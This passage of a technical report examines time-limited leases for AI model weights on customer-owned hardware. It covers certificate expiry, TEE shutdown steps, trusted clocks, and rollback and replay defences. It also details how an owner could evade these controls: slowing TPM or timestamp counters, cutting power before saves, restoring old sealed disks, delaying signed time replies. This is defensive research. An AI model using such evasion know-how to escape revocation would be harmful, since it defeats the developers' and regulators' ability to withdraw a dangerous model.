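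The server's grace period helps in outages that leave the connection and the signing service working. If the vendor's payment system fails, for example, the server could keep issuing one-day tokens instead of treating every customer as unpaid. The grace period could also let a customer who returns after three days offline resume without reactivating the product, although the product would have been stopped for at least two of those days. It doesn't help air-gapped sites, customers with a broken cable, or any customer when the signing service is down for longer than the token lasts.

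The design guards well against mistakes. In a system where one setting controls both the grace period and the revocation delay, a sales team that grants a customer a generous grace period also lengthens the delay, perhaps without realising it. Assuncao's signing software would reject such a change.

### Web certificates

The web is a large working example of expiry replacing revocation. A website proves its identity to browsers with a *certificate*, a signed statement that links its name to a cryptographic key. If someone steals the key, the issuer is supposed to revoke the certificate. Browsers can check a published list of revoked certificates or ask the issuer about a particular one.

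Neither method works well, for reasons listed in *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) from the CA/Browser Forum, where certificate issuers and browser makers agree on rules. Checking slows down web pages, the services that answer the checks can be overloaded or out of date, and issuers do not always revoke on time. By contrast, the ballot states, "certificate validity periods, and their enforcement by relying parties, are incredibly reliable". The Forum also argues that the information in a certificate becomes less trustworthy with age, for instance because a domain has changed hands, and that shorter lifetimes limit the damage from certificates issued by mistake.

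Under the ballot, the maximum certificate lifetime fell from 398 days to 200 in March 2026 and will fall to 100 in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029, according to *SC081v3 and the 47‑Day Certificate Era* (2025). DigiCert, an issuer, explains the 47 days as a 31-day month, half of a 30-day month and one spare day. Twenty-five issuers and all four browser makers voted in favour, five issuers abstained and nobody voted against. TWCA, one of the issuers that abstained, called the step from 100 days to 47 too drastic and feared that websites unable to automate renewal would give up encryption, according to a statement quoted by Scott Helme.

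Let's Encrypt, a free issuer, already goes further. Its default certificates last 90 days, and its *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans* commits it to a maximum of 45 days by February 2028. Since January 2026, any customer has been able to request a certificate that lasts 160 hours, a little over six days. McPherrin calls revocation unreliable and says that many users remain exposed to a stolen key until the certificate expires (*6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available*, 2026). According to ISRG, the organisation behind Let's Encrypt, the six-day certificates do not contain an address where a browser could check for revocation. The six-day certificates are optional because many customers have not fully automated their renewals.

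The lease formulas apply directly, with no grace period. Certbot, a popular renewal program, renews when a third of the lifetime is left, or half if the lifetime is under ten days, as Slashdot's *The EFF's 'Certbot' Now Supports Six-Day Certs* reports. This gives:

| Certificate lifetime (*L*) | Renewed after (*R*) | Revocation delay | Outage tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 60 days | 90 days | 30 days |
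| 45 days | 30 days | 45 days | 15 days |
| 160 hours | 80 hours | 160 hours | 80 hours |

On 8 May 2026 Let's Encrypt stopped issuing certificates for about two and a half hours after discovering that some of its intermediate certificates lacked a required field. Existing certificates kept working, but renewals failed, and the cloud company DigitalOcean could not set up some new services. Taylor (2026), in *Let's Encrypt Is Down. Renewals Are Next*, warns that six-day certificates leave only hours of margin in such an outage. Certbot's schedule leaves a margin of 80 hours, more than thirty times the length of this outage, so a site that was renewing normally would have kept working.

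The rules no longer require issuers to revoke short-lived certificates. When the Forum discussed this change, one participant in the mailing-list thread *Following up* objected that a stolen key might then stay usable for up to ten days, while other certificates had to be revoked within 24 hours. The reply was that many browsers already behaved this way by default. According to *SC-63*, the text of the proposal, the ten-day limit matched the longest time for which the existing rules let a revocation list or an issuer's answer remain valid. A saved list therefore works like a lease, since a browser relying on it could miss a revocation for just as long.

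This is good evidence that expiry works better than a message that may not arrive, but it is little evidence of whether expiry can be enforced against the owner of a machine. A website cannot extend its own certificate because the visitor's browser checks it, and the visitor wants protection from impostors. With a leased model, the machine that checks the lease belongs to the person who wants to keep the model.

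### What has to happen when the lease ends

As with the encrypted cloud disk, withholding a key stops only the next load, and a model already in memory keeps running.

NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* lists tests for customers to run before relying on the company's architecture. In one, the model provider disables the key, and decryption should fail "during boot or startup". In another, the key service is down or refuses the request, and the model software must not run without the service's permission. Neither test covers a model that is already answering requests when the provider disables the key. NVIDIA's *Workload and Model Lifecycle* says that temporary readable files disappear at shutdown, but does not say that losing permission causes a shutdown.

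The software inside the TEE therefore has to do the work. At the deadline, it should:

1. refuse new requests
2. finish or cancel the requests already running
3. overwrite the weights in the memory of the GPU and the main processor, along with any temporary readable copies
4. erase the decryption key, since otherwise the software could load the weights again from the encrypted file on disk
5. shut down the protected virtual machine.

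The customer may keep the encrypted file. If the parties settle their dispute, the machine can go through attestation and key release again.

A customer who removes the expiry rule changes the software's fingerprint and so cannot obtain the key. The rule should run before each request, not only in a separate timer program, because the host computer decides when each virtual processor runs, and an owner might find a way to delay the timer while the model keeps answering.

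An owner can also pause the whole virtual machine before the deadline. The model can't answer queries while paused. When the machine resumes, the software must check the time before doing anything else, which requires a timer that kept running during the pause. The weights stay unencrypted in the GPU's memory throughout the pause, so an owner willing to open the chip has more time to try to read them.

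Work that the system has already accepted needs its own time limit. API Evangelist (2026) describes four steps in revocation: deciding to revoke, spreading the news, refusing the next use, and stopping work already accepted, such as queued jobs and open connections. A lease makes the second step unnecessary because it expires without a message from the developer. The fourth is easy to overlook with AI agents, which can work on one task for hours. If the software lets accepted jobs finish, the length of the longest permitted job adds to the revocation delay. In the earlier example, a customer who starts a 20-hour job just before the deadline could keep using the model for 92 hours after the developer's decision, instead of 72.

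### Should the model stop, degrade or continue?

Deochake argues that stopping is the right default where an AI agent could do irreversible harm, but concedes that freezing honest agents after 40 seconds without heartbeats is unacceptable for critical work. The parties have to choose the rule for failed renewals when they install the model, before anyone knows why a renewal will fail. If testers have found that the model can help someone build a biological weapon, every extra day of use is dangerous. If the customer has missed a payment, an extra month of use costs the developer a month's fee. If a broken cable has blocked the renewal, stopping the model achieves nothing and may hurt patients.

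Stopping at once is the easiest rule to check and the only one that fully removes a dangerous model, but it is also the hardest on people who depend on the model. In June 2026 a US export-control order gave Anthropic roughly 90 minutes to restrict access to two of its Claude models, which then went offline for 18 days, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic could switch them off because it hosted them. Customers with the 72-hour arrangement would have had up to three days to prepare, but the developer could not have complied with a 90-minute order on a machine whose owner did not cooperate.

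Certificate issuers sometimes delay revocation because a sudden stop would harm users. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC6 version 3* (2018) relaxed a rule that required issuers to revoke certificates within 24 hours for 15 kinds of problem. The most serious problems still have that deadline, but issuers now have up to five days for many others, because customers who could not replace a certificate in time suffered undue harm. In 2020 Let's Encrypt found a bug affecting about three million certificates, and Taylor recounts that it left around a million of them in place past the deadline because revoking them would have broken too much of the web. A developer whose model runs in hundreds of hospitals would be under similar pressure to renew their leases.

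A second option is to *degrade*, or continue with reduced service. The software might answer fewer requests, serve only named staff, or refuse new projects. This makes sense during a grace period because it gives a hospital time to change its procedures. It is weak as a permanent measure because the weights stay in memory, and a dangerous model can do harm even at ten requests an hour. A better long-term option is to switch to a smaller or older model that the developer is willing to leave in place on a long lease. The hospital would keep some help, and the machine could still erase the model that the developer wants back.

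Continuing at full strength means giving up revocation and relying on contracts and courts. That can be reasonable where losing the model would probably kill someone and misuse would do little damage. Amsüss makes a limited version of this argument for a scientific instrument in a valley without mobile reception. Students visit once a week, and repairs require cutting the power, after which the instrument loses the date. If it then rejected every token, nobody could use it until someone travelled back for a new one, so Amsüss accepts some risk that it will accept an expired token. At worst, a former student uses the instrument for too long, which is far less harmful than the worst outcome with a powerful AI model.

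A customer might ask for an emergency button that lets local staff extend the lease once by, say, two days. The developer should always include those two days in the revocation delay, because an owner determined to keep the model will declare an emergency. An early warning may be the most useful safeguard for the customer. In the 72-hour example, the software can raise an alarm when the first renewal fails, which leaves staff 66 hours to repair the connection or find another way to work.

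### What a restart can destroy

The 66 hours are guaranteed only if the machine stays on, because a restart wipes the key from protected memory. If a power failure also cuts the network, the machine restarts with no key and no way to request one, so the model stays off even though the lease has days left. To avoid this, the TEE can store the key on disk, encrypted so that only the same software on the same chip can read it. It must also store the lease's deadline and prevent the owner from restoring an older copy of both.

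Losing the record of a grace period can cut off an honest customer too early. Liferay, which makes software for business websites, had a licensing service called LCS that allowed a grace period after a subscription ended. *LCS Grace Period in a Containerized Environment* (Clay, 2025) describes customers whose servers lost their connection to the service immediately. They ran Liferay in *containers*, packages of software that a computer deletes and recreates at each restart. The service treated each new container as a new server with no grace period in progress. The remedy was to preserve a small file containing the server's identity and the time of its last contact.

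If the software starts a new grace period whenever it finds no record, a dishonest owner can make a 48-hour grace period last forever by deleting the record and restarting every 47 hours. The software should therefore treat a missing record as an expired lease, even though this will sometimes lock out a customer whose disk has failed.

The machine also has to repeatedly save its count of elapsed time. Amsüss recommends storing the count across power cuts but allows a device to save it less often, because frequent writing wears out its memory. A machine that saves once an hour can lose almost an hour from its count if it is restarted just before a save. An owner who restarts it before every save could keep a one-day lease going for weeks.

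## How can a machine know the time when its owner may falsify it?

The revocation delays calculated so far are correct only if the machine's timer is accurate. The owner has a reason to slow the timer, because that makes a lease last longer.

Software can need three things from a clock. The first is the *date*, for example to check whether 1 March has passed. A newly installed server has no internal source for the date, so it must get it from outside at least once. The second is *elapsed time*, such as whether 24 hours have gone by since the last request, which a counter that ticks at a known rate can measure. The third is *order*, such as which of two licenses is newer, and this requires only a number that never goes down. The renewal exchange described earlier relies on elapsed time, which works well while the machine stays on. After a restart, the software also needs the date to work out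 how long the machine was off.

*SoK* (Nasrullah and Anwar, 2025), a survey of attacks on digital clocks, sorts attacks into those that make a clock jump, those that change its speed and those that make it less precise. An owner who wants to stretch a lease can set the clock back, slow it, freeze it by pausing the machine or cutting its power, or delay the messages that bring the correct time. Setting the clock forward only ends the lease sooner, so it is more useful to a saboteur than to the owner.

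### The operating system's clock

An ordinary computer gets its time from a quartz crystal that vibrates at a nearly constant frequency. A counter adds up the vibrations, and the operating system converts the count into a date, using a starting point it usually gets from the network. Anyone who administers the machine can also change the date with a command, so the owner can control the time that software in a TEE reads from the operating system.

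Companies that sell conventional software add checks for clock rollback. Foundry's *How to resolve the "Clock setback detected" error message* describes a check that looks at when system files last changed. If some of those dates are in the future, somebody has probably set the clock back. The check also catches honest users who once changed the date for a test, and a bug in one version of macOS caused similar errors, so Foundry publishes commands that find files with future dates and change those dates to the present. A dishonest user could run the same commands after setting the clock back.

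Vendors differ in how much clock error they allow. Zebra's *Time Tampering* describes devices that treat any backward change as a license error, while Autodesk's *About System Date and Time License Errors* allows changes of up to two days. Other vendors compare the customer's clock with a license server's. IBM's *What causes "Licensing Error* allows a difference of four hours, and NVIDIA's *NLS client fails to acquire a license* allows ten minutes. NVIDIA says the refusal guards against clocks being wound back and lists it as "Not a bug", although a common cause is a computer that missed the change to or from summer time.

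Comparing two clocks is a better test than comparing a clock with files on the same disk, as long as different people control the two clocks. But NVIDIA tells customers to correct the clock on any license server they host. A customer who can correct both clocks can also set both back by a month, and the difference between them will still be zero.

These checks test whether a clock has gone backwards or disagrees with another clock. A clock that runs at half speed passes the file test because it never goes backwards.

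### Counters inside the processor

Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) is a TEE that protects part of a program, called an *enclave*, rather than a whole virtual machine. SGX used to include a function for reading trusted time. The operating system carried the function's replies, and Nasrullah and Anwar point out that a hostile operating system could delay them. Intel deprecated the function in 2020, according to *An Open-source Implementation and Security Analysis of Triad's TEE Trusted Time Protocol* (Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and Simonet-Boulogne, 2025).

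Intel's *Unable to find Alternatives to Monotonic Counter Application Programming Interfaces* states that an enclave on a Linux server cannot get trusted time from SGX. Intel adds elsewhere that server hardware lacks the component that supplied it. Intel refers developers to a separate security chip or a remote time source, which the enclave has to reach through the unprotected part of the program, where the owner can still delay the answer.

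Processors also have a *timestamp counter*, which rises at a fixed rate while the processor is on. On one server that Bettinger and colleagues used, it rose by about 2.9 billion a second. Newer versions of SGX let an enclave read the counter directly, and nobody can change the value while the enclave runs uninterrupted. But the operating system controls when the enclave runs and can write a new value to the counter during an interruption. The *hypervisor*, the host software that runs virtual machines, can also add an offset to the counter or change its apparent speed. The owner can therefore set this clock back, slow it, or hide a long pause. A newer SGX feature lets the enclave run its own code after each interruption, so the enclave can detect an interruption but not measure its length.

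An enclave can test the counter's speed by counting how many simple instructions it completes while the counter advances by a set amount. Bettinger and colleagues ran this test 10,000 times, for about five milliseconds each. Apart from two outliers, the results fell within a range of ten instructions, out of about 632,000. The test can therefore expose a counter that suddenly slows down, provided the processor core runs at a constant speed. It cannot show how many ticks make a real second, so the enclave has to learn that from outside.

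TEEs that protect a whole virtual machine have better clocks. AMD's *SecureTSC* gives the virtual machine a timestamp counter that the host cannot change. In *Not So Secure TSC*, Juffinger, Neela and Gruss cut an AMD server's own counter from 10.1 trillion to 2 trillion in 2.5 seconds, and the protected machine's counter was unaffected. Pausing the virtual machine should not stop its counter either, because the counter follows the processor's running time.

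The host chooses the counter's frequency when it launches the virtual machine, but cannot change it later. Juffinger and colleagues ran virtual machines with counters set to one, two and three billion ticks a second. The software should therefore get the frequency from AMD's security processor rather than assume it. If the software assumed three billion when the host had chosen one billion, it would count three real days as one.

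Intel's equivalent is part of its Trust Domain Extensions (TDX). According to Bettinger and colleagues, if the hypervisor shifts the counter while the protected machine is not running, an error occurs when the machine tries to resume. This tampering therefore stops the model instead of extending the lease.

The AMD counter starts again from zero when the server restarts, including after a power cut, so a lease cannot use it to measure the time the server spent off. Juffinger and colleagues were studying the counter as a privacy problem, because it reveals how long a processor has been on, and two virtual machines that report the same running time are probably on the same server. If only the virtual machine restarts, the count should continue, although the researchers suspected that AMD's firmware was unfinished, so later versions may behave differently.

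SecureTSC and TDX protect the counter from hostile software, but a customer can also tamper with the hardware. Nasrullah and Anwar describe experiments in which a laser changed the frequency of a quartz crystal, and warn that an attacker could do the same to the crystal that drives a computer's counters. This would take a lot of effort for only a few extra days of use.

### The clock in a security chip

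Many computers contain a *Trusted Platform Module* (TPM), a security component that stores keys and signs reports about the machine. TCG, the industry body that defines TPMs, specifies two measures of time in its *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2019). *Time* counts the milliseconds since the timing circuit was last powered on. *Clock* survives restarts, and software can set it forward but not back. A change of ownership resets Clock to zero but also makes keys tied to the previous owner unusable.

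A developer can attach a rule to a key so that the TPM will not use the key once Clock passes a chosen value. This is the closest thing to an expiring key in common hardware. Clock resists rollback well, and an expired key stays expired.

Slowing the clock is possible, however. The specification lets a TPM's clock run up to 15% fast or slow, and lets software adjust its speed by up to 15% to correct this. TCG estimates that misusing this adjustment could make the clock run as much as 32.5% slow. The adjustment requires platform or owner authorisation, and the customer is likely to have both.

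Freezing the TPM's Clock is even easier. Clock need not advance while the power is off, and the TPM may save it to permanent memory as rarely as once every 2^22 milliseconds, or about 70 minutes. After a sudden power cut, Clock resumes from the last saved value, so the owner of a chip that saves this rarely can keep reusing the same hour by cutting the power before each save, as with the saved lease count described earlier. TCG acknowledges that an adversary "may effectively stop the passage of time so that objects never expire".

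The TPM provides two partial defences. A flag called *Safe* turns off after a sudden power cut and turns back on when the TPM next saves its clock. If the software refuses to run until the flag is on, the owner cannot keep reusing the same hour, but an honest customer may have to wait up to 70 minutes after every power failure. The TPM also counts its resets, and TCG's example rule allows access for 20 minutes or two reboots. A server that runs for months would need a larger allowance, and a site with unreliable electricity could use that up.

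Even with these defences, Clock does not count the time the machine spends switched off. The owner gains no extra running time, but the rest of the lease remains when the machine is switched back on. A customer with 60 days left could put the server in storage for two years and then use all 60. The lease therefore limits total running time without limiting how many calendar days pass before revocation takes effect, so a machine that holds a dangerous model remains a threat for as long as it is in storage.

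### Asking neighbouring machines

Researchers have tried to give SGX enclaves a better clock by combining several imperfect ones. T3E, which Hamidy, Philippaerts and Joosen published in 2023, passes readings from a TPM to an enclave. Each reading takes tens to hundreds of milliseconds to obtain, so the enclave may use it a fixed number of times before it must stop and wait for a new one. If an attacker delays the readings, the application slows down, and its users are supposed to notice.

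*Triad* (Fernandez, Brito and Fetzer, 2023) objects that a reading can be delayed indefinitely if the user never gives up waiting. The user of a leased model may be the attacker, and so will not complain. Limiting the uses of each reading still helps. If each is good for 100 answers, an owner who obtained a reading a minute before the deadline and delivered it a year later would get only 100 more answers, because the next reading would show that the lease had ended. But the limit is hard to choose. Bettinger and colleagues note that the right one depends on the program, its workload and the hardware, and one that is too low would keep stopping an honest customer's model. T3E also inherits the TPM's weaknesses, including the adjustable speed of its clock.

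Triad uses neighbouring machines instead of a TPM. Three enclaves on a local network each keep time with their own timestamp counter. After an interruption, an enclave treats its own time as unreliable and requests the time from a neighbour. It contacts an outside time server only if all three enclaves' times are unreliable at once. Fernandez and colleagues found that an enclave could run for at most about 1.6 seconds without an interruption, so it requests the time from its neighbours often. In a 500-second test, the system needed the outside server only once.

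To keep time from going backwards, a Triad enclave adopts a neighbour's time only if it is later than its own. Otherwise it keeps its own time and adds the smallest possible step. Each enclave also measures how many ticks of its counter make a second. It requests a reply from the outside server after a set delay and counts the ticks in the meantime.

Bettinger and colleagues attacked this calibration. They could not get the original program, so they wrote their own from the published description and ran three nodes, one of them compromised. The attacker could not read the encrypted messages but could delay them. When the outside server waited one second before replying, the attacker held the reply for another 100 milliseconds. The node counted about 1.1 seconds of ticks and treated them as one second. From then on, its clock lost 91 milliseconds every second.

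The neighbouring nodes could have corrected the slow clock, but a node queries them only after an interruption. The attacker used control of the operating system to make interruptions rare, most of them more than five minutes apart, so the clock stayed slow in between.

Delaying the server's immediate replies made the compromised clock run fast instead, gaining 113 milliseconds every second. The honest nodes then jumped ahead too, because Triad's rule favours the latest time. An owner who wants to keep a model would slow the clock. Speeding it up would let a single hostile machine end other customers' leases early.

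Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues (2026), in *TriHaRd*, redesigned the system to resist these attacks:

- A node calibrates its counter over a long period, such as 100 seconds, so a short delay matters less.
- Its clock may drift from the outside server's by at most 15 microseconds per second. With a check every 64 seconds, that allows a difference of 960 microseconds.
- Neighbours check each other's clocks but never copy them, so a false time cannot spread.
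- A node has to repeat the check with its neighbours after every interruption, and after 1.5 seconds even if there has been none.
- If the counter jumps too far during an interruption, the node raises an alarm. The tests set this limit at 100 microseconds.

TriHaRd tolerates *f* bad nodes in a group of 2*f* + 1, or two in a group of five. A node can give out the time only if two neighbours' clocks agree with its own. If two of the five nodes are bad, each has only one other bad node to agree with it and needs at least one honest neighbour to agree as well, so it has to keep its clock nearly right.

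In a test with three TriHaRd nodes, one of them under attack, the attacked node's time stayed within 130 microseconds of the correct time. By comparison, Triad's attacked node lost 93 milliseconds every second. Hiding the slow clock required repeated jumps that each interrupted the attacked TriHaRd node, so it could provide timestamps only 60% of the time, against 99.98% for the honest nodes. Without an attack, TriHaRd nodes on separate cloud machines stayed within a millisecond of the reference clock.

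### When one customer owns every node

Five machines in one customer's server room do not satisfy TriHaRd's assumption that most hosts are honest. The owner cannot forge messages, because the enclaves run genuine software and encrypt what they send. But he can slow all five counters together, and the nodes will then agree on the wrong time.

The outside server is not enough to prevent this. Bettinger and colleagues explain that an attacker can delay the server's replies so that a slow clock appears to match them. They rely on honest neighbours to expose the delay, but this deployment has none. The only remaining guarantee is of order, since the software, while running, still rejects a counter that goes backwards.

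Neither TriHaRd nor Triad can start without reaching an outside server. A TriHaRd node gives out no time until it has checked its clock against the server, and a Triad node needs the server to calibrate its counter. Triad also stops whenever all its nodes lose their time at once. This is a safe way to fail, but a model at an air-gapped site would never run.

The customer could install a time server on site, but would then control the date. The developer could instead supply a time server in a sealed box that the customer cannot open or adjust. The box would then provide the security, and the group of neighbouring machines would add little, because the box could serve a single machine equally well. Research on groups of enclaves is therefore more useful for a cloud with many independent operators than for a model on one customer's premises.

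### Signed time from outside

A machine with a network connection can get the time from a server that the developer trusts. Roughtime and Network Time Security, a protected version of the internet's standard Network Time Protocol (NTP), both authenticate the server's replies and tie each one to a particular request. In Roughtime, the machine sends a nonce and the server signs a reply that covers both the nonce and the time, so the owner cannot change the time or reuse an old reply.

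The owner can still delay the server's reply. Suppose the machine requests the time at noon and the server immediately signs a reply that gives noon, but the owner delivers it at three o'clock. The signature and the nonce are both correct, so a machine that simply copies the time sets its clock three hours behind. Fernandez and colleagues note that secured time protocols in general do not defend against such delays.

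NTP tries to correct for ordinary network delays by using four times. The machine sends its request at *T*1 and receives the reply at *T*4, both by its own clock. The server receives the request at *T*2 and replies at *T*3, both by the server's clock. The machine then adjusts its clock by

((*T*2 − *T*1) + (*T*3 − *T*4)) / 2.

The formula assumes that the request and the reply took equally long. If the machine's clock was already right, then *T*1, *T*2 and *T*3 are all noon in the example and *T*4 is three o'clock. The result is minus 90 minutes, so the correction sets an accurate clock back by that amount.

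Lease software can avoid this by adding the whole waiting time to the time in the reply, as if the server had signed the reply at the moment the request left. In the example, it adds three hours to noon and gets three o'clock. If the request was delayed instead of the reply, the machine's clock will be ahead and the lease will end early, so the owner gains nothing by delaying messages. The renewal exchange described earlier has the same effect because it counts the lease from the time of the request. The software could also reject any reply that takes more than, say, ten seconds.

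Both defences need a timer that the owner cannot slow or freeze while the message is in transit. SecureTSC can provide the timer and a signed reply can provide the date, so the two work well together at a connected site. After each restart, the software would request the date again before decrypting the weights.

At an air-gapped site, where a courier might need three days to bring back a signed date, the software has to assume that the trip may have used up three days of the lease. After a power cut, the model also could not restart until the courier returned, even if the key and the deadline were stored on disk, because the software would have no trusted current date to compare with the deadline.

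### Time from satellites

Navigation satellites continuously broadcast the time, which is attractive for an isolated site because it can receive the signal through an antenna without sending anything out. But the owner controls the antenna. Nasrullah and Anwar point out that someone with access to a GPS receiver can unplug the antenna and connect a cheap device that generates a false signal. An attacker can also record a genuine signal and replay it late, or jam the signal.

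Galileo, the European satellite system, authenticates its open signal by sending a short code with the data and revealing the key for checking that code only later. A forger who does not yet have the key cannot produce a valid code. But the receiver must already know roughly what time it is. If its clock is far enough behind, a forger can wait for the key, create a false message and deliver it while the key is still secret according to the receiver's clock. Nasrullah and Anwar describe the same circular problem in NTP's broadcast mode, where authentication depends on the devices' clocks already being roughly right.

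Authenticated satellite time protects much better against an outsider with a transmitter than against the receiver's owner. An owner who wants to keep a model can record the genuine signal, including its authentication codes and keys, switch the server off for a year, and play the recording when he turns it back on. The receiver cannot send the satellite a nonce, so it cannot request a fresh response. A timer that kept running while the server was off would reveal the replay, but the processor's counter restarts from zero.

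### What clock errors do to a 90-day lease

Ordinary clock error hardly matters over a 90-day lease. The drift of 15 microseconds per second that TriHaRd allows would add up to about two minutes. Nasrullah and Anwar say that cheap crystals can drift by several minutes a day. At three minutes a day, the error after 90 days would be four and a half hours, which is still small compared with the lease.

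Deliberate manipulation matters much more. To find how long the lease really lasts, divide 90 days by the clock's speed as a fraction of real time:

| Clock and manipulation | Clock speed | Real running time |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate to 15 parts per million, no tampering | 99.9985% | 90 days and 2 minutes |
| Triad node with delayed calibration replies | 91% | 99 days |
| TPM Clock slowed by 32.5% | 67.5% | 133 days |
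| SecureTSC at one billion ticks a second, when the software assumes three billion | 33% | 270 days |
| TPM Clock with the power cut before every save | 0% | No limit |

The 133-day figure may be slightly too high. TCG derives its 32.5% by compounding two 15% errors. A clock slowed by 15%, then by another 15%, runs at 72.25% of its proper speed, which would stretch the lease to about 125 days.

A developer who has only a TPM could allow for the slowest possible clock. To be sure that the model stops within 90 days of running time, the developer would set the limit at 90 × 0.675, or about 61 days on the TPM's clock. An honest customer with an accurate chip would lose the model about a month early unless a renewal arrived first.

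## How are old licenses and old saved states reused, and what prevents it?

A lease depends on memory as well as time. However accurate its clock, the software has to remember when the lease began and how much of it the customer has used. The machine's owner stores those records on his disks and handles every message from the license issuer, so he can keep old copies and present them again. Four kinds of old copy could help him:

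- An old license could restart a lease that has run out.
- An old signed time, such as a time server's statement that it was noon on 1 March, could set the clock back.
- An old revocation list, which names the licenses a developer has cancelled, would leave out any license cancelled since.
- An old copy of the machine's own saved state could bring back a record from when most of the lease remained.

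Presenting an old license, time or list is a replay attack, and restoring an old saved state is state rollback. The old copies are genuine, so a forgery check will not detect them, and the software also needs evidence that the copy it is using is current.

### Nonces and the freeze attack

A nonce provides evidence that a license or a signed time is recent. The software rejects an old reply because it contains the wrong nonce. Over a network, the exchange adds almost no overhead.

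The software must remember the nonce until the reply arrives, which may take days at an air-gapped site. If it keeps the nonce only in protected memory, a power cut during the courier's trip makes the returning license useless. If it saves the nonce to disk, the owner can copy the disk while the request is open, use the license, and later restore the copy and use the same license again. So when the exchange is too slow to rely on memory, the nonce prevents reuse only if the owner can't roll back the machine's saved state.

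A published revocation list is the same for everyone, so it can't contain each machine's nonce. Version numbers help a little, because software that has received list 42 can reject list 41. But the owner can withhold list 42. The Update Framework's *Security* page calls this problem an *indefinite freeze attack* when it occurs in software updates. The attacker keeps presenting files that the computer has already received, which prevents it from detecting newer ones.

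The Update Framework, an open specification for protecting software updates, uses an expiry date to defend against freezing. An automated service regularly signs a small timestamp file that identifies the latest release information. The computer notes the time when it starts checking for updates and rejects the file if it has expired by then. Red Hat's *Updating The Update Framework metadata files* gives an example in which the timestamp file lasts 10 days and the other files last 26 weeks. With those settings, an attacker could hide a new release for up to 10 days before the computer reported a problem.

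This defence needs trusted time, and it assumes that the computer's user wants the updates and will act on a warning. The owner of a leased model would be the one blocking the updates, so the software would have to stop by itself when the revocation list expired. The list would then work as a lease, like a browser's saved revocation list, and a developer who can get a new list to the site every 10 days could send a new license instead.

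### A virtual machine restored from day 1

Software in a TEE saves its records by *sealing* them, which means encrypting them with a key that depends on the chip and the program. The owner cannot read or alter a sealed file, but he can copy it and put it back later. *MammothDP* (2026) describes a case much like a lease, in which a program answers statistical questions about private data under a *privacy budget*, a limit on how much its answers may reveal about individuals. After each answer, the program subtracts the amount used and seals the remaining budget. If the owner restores an earlier sealed file, the program can use the same budget again.

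Suppose a protected virtual machine runs a model on a 90-day lease and saves its usage record to disk every hour. At the end of day 1, the record shows 89 days left, and the owner copies the disk. At the end of day 89, when one day is left, the owner restores the old disk and restarts the virtual machine. The record again shows 89 days left. If nothing detects the switch, the model will run until day 178, which is 88 days too long, and the owner can restore the copy again before then.

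On an ordinary server, the saved copy could also include the program's working memory, and the program would resume with no sign of an interruption. SGX prevents this for enclaves, as Briongos, Karame and colleagues (2026), in *The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications*, explain, because the hardware will not let anyone copy one enclave's memory into another. An owner limited to the disk has to start the software afresh, which gives it a chance to make checks:

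| Check at startup on day 89 | What the software finds | Exposes the rollback? |
|---|---|---|
| Signature on the license | Genuine | No |
| Nonce in the license | Matches the nonce on the restored disk | No |
| Operating system's clock | Whatever date the owner has set | No |
| Processor's timestamp counter, compared with a saved reading | 88 more days, unless the server has restarted | Only if the server has stayed on |
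| Virtual TPM | Restored to day 1 with everything else | No |
| Count of hourly saves in separate hardware | 2,136 saves, where the record shows 24 | Yes |
| Request to the issuer | One day left on the issuer's records | Yes |

A host can give each virtual machine a *virtual TPM*, a software imitation of the security chip. *SvTPM* (2019) addressed rollback by linking a virtual TPM's count of failed password attempts to hardware counters in Intel machines. Each machine had only 256 of these counters, and Intel has since withdrawn them.

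### Counters that only go up

The count of saves in the example is a *monotonic counter*, a stored number that hardware allows to go up but never down. The software writes the counter's next value into each record it saves, then raises the counter to match. At startup it compares the two, and if the counter is higher, the record is old.

*CRISP* (Hartono, Brito and Fetzer, 2024), a system for SGX, halts when the number in the saved record doesn't match the counter. This can also happen to an honest customer if the power fails after the software saves a record but before it raises the counter. *Nimble* (Angel, Basu and colleagues, 2023) avoids a similar problem by treating a record that is exactly one ahead of the counter as an interrupted save, which the software then completes.

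Lease software should also deduct each hour from the lease in advance, so that an owner gains nothing by cutting the power just before each save. If the software records the coming hour as used, raises the counter, and only then answers requests, a restart loses the rest of that hour. An honest customer loses up to an hour with each power cut, which hardly matters over 90 days.

Counters are slow and wear out, which is a serious problem for a database that saves many times a second, but leases need far fewer increments. The limits and speeds below come from a comparison by Hartono and colleagues. eMMC is a common type of flash storage that can include a counter.

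| Counter | Limit on increments | Time per increment | Lifetime at one a second | Lifetime at one an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGX (withdrawn) | 1.05 million | 80–250 milliseconds | 12 days | 120 years |
| TPM | 300,000 to 1.4 million | about 25 milliseconds | 3 to 16 days | 34 to 160 years |
| eMMC flash | 4.3 billion | about 20 milliseconds | 136 years | 490,000 years |

An owner who can reset the counter may be able to reuse an old lease. Matetic, Ahmed and colleagues (2017) found in *ROTE* that reinstalling SGX's supporting software or removing the motherboard battery deleted all the SGX counters. Lease software would have to treat a missing counter, like a missing grace-period record, as an expired lease.

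Intel withdrew these counters together with SGX's trusted time, which relied on the same component. Personal computers have that component, but a member of Intel's support staff told a developer posting as Jangid__Mohit_Kumar that Intel dropped the counters everywhere because servers were the biggest market for SGX. According to *CVM-Store* (2026), protected virtual machines also lack monotonic counters and have to rely on a trusted party outside the virtual machine.

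A TPM in the same server could be used instead, but many TPMs are now *firmware TPMs*, which run inside the main processor and keep their records in a separate flash chip. The records are encrypted, but someone with access to the flash chip can copy them and later restore the old copy. To prevent this, newer machines use flash chips with a built-in monotonic counter.

In *Hello Again*, Werling, Prein and colleagues (2026) tested this protection on Intel and AMD computers, using physical access and cheap equipment. Two AMD desktops without the newer flash accepted an old copy of the records. Simple copying failed on the machines with the newer flash, but the team still restored old records by exploiting flaws in one manufacturer's flash chips and in AMD's controller. This erased the TPM's record of earlier wrong guesses, so the team could try every four-digit Windows PIN in 40 hours instead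 of 69 days. None of the companies committed to fixing the underlying flaws, although Microsoft raised its recommended minimum PIN length to six digits.

A lease counter in the same flash memory would revert along with the record of wrong guesses. A separate TPM chip stores its records internally, so it is a better place for the counter. However, its wiring to the processor is exposed, and attackers have used that wiring to reset the chip.

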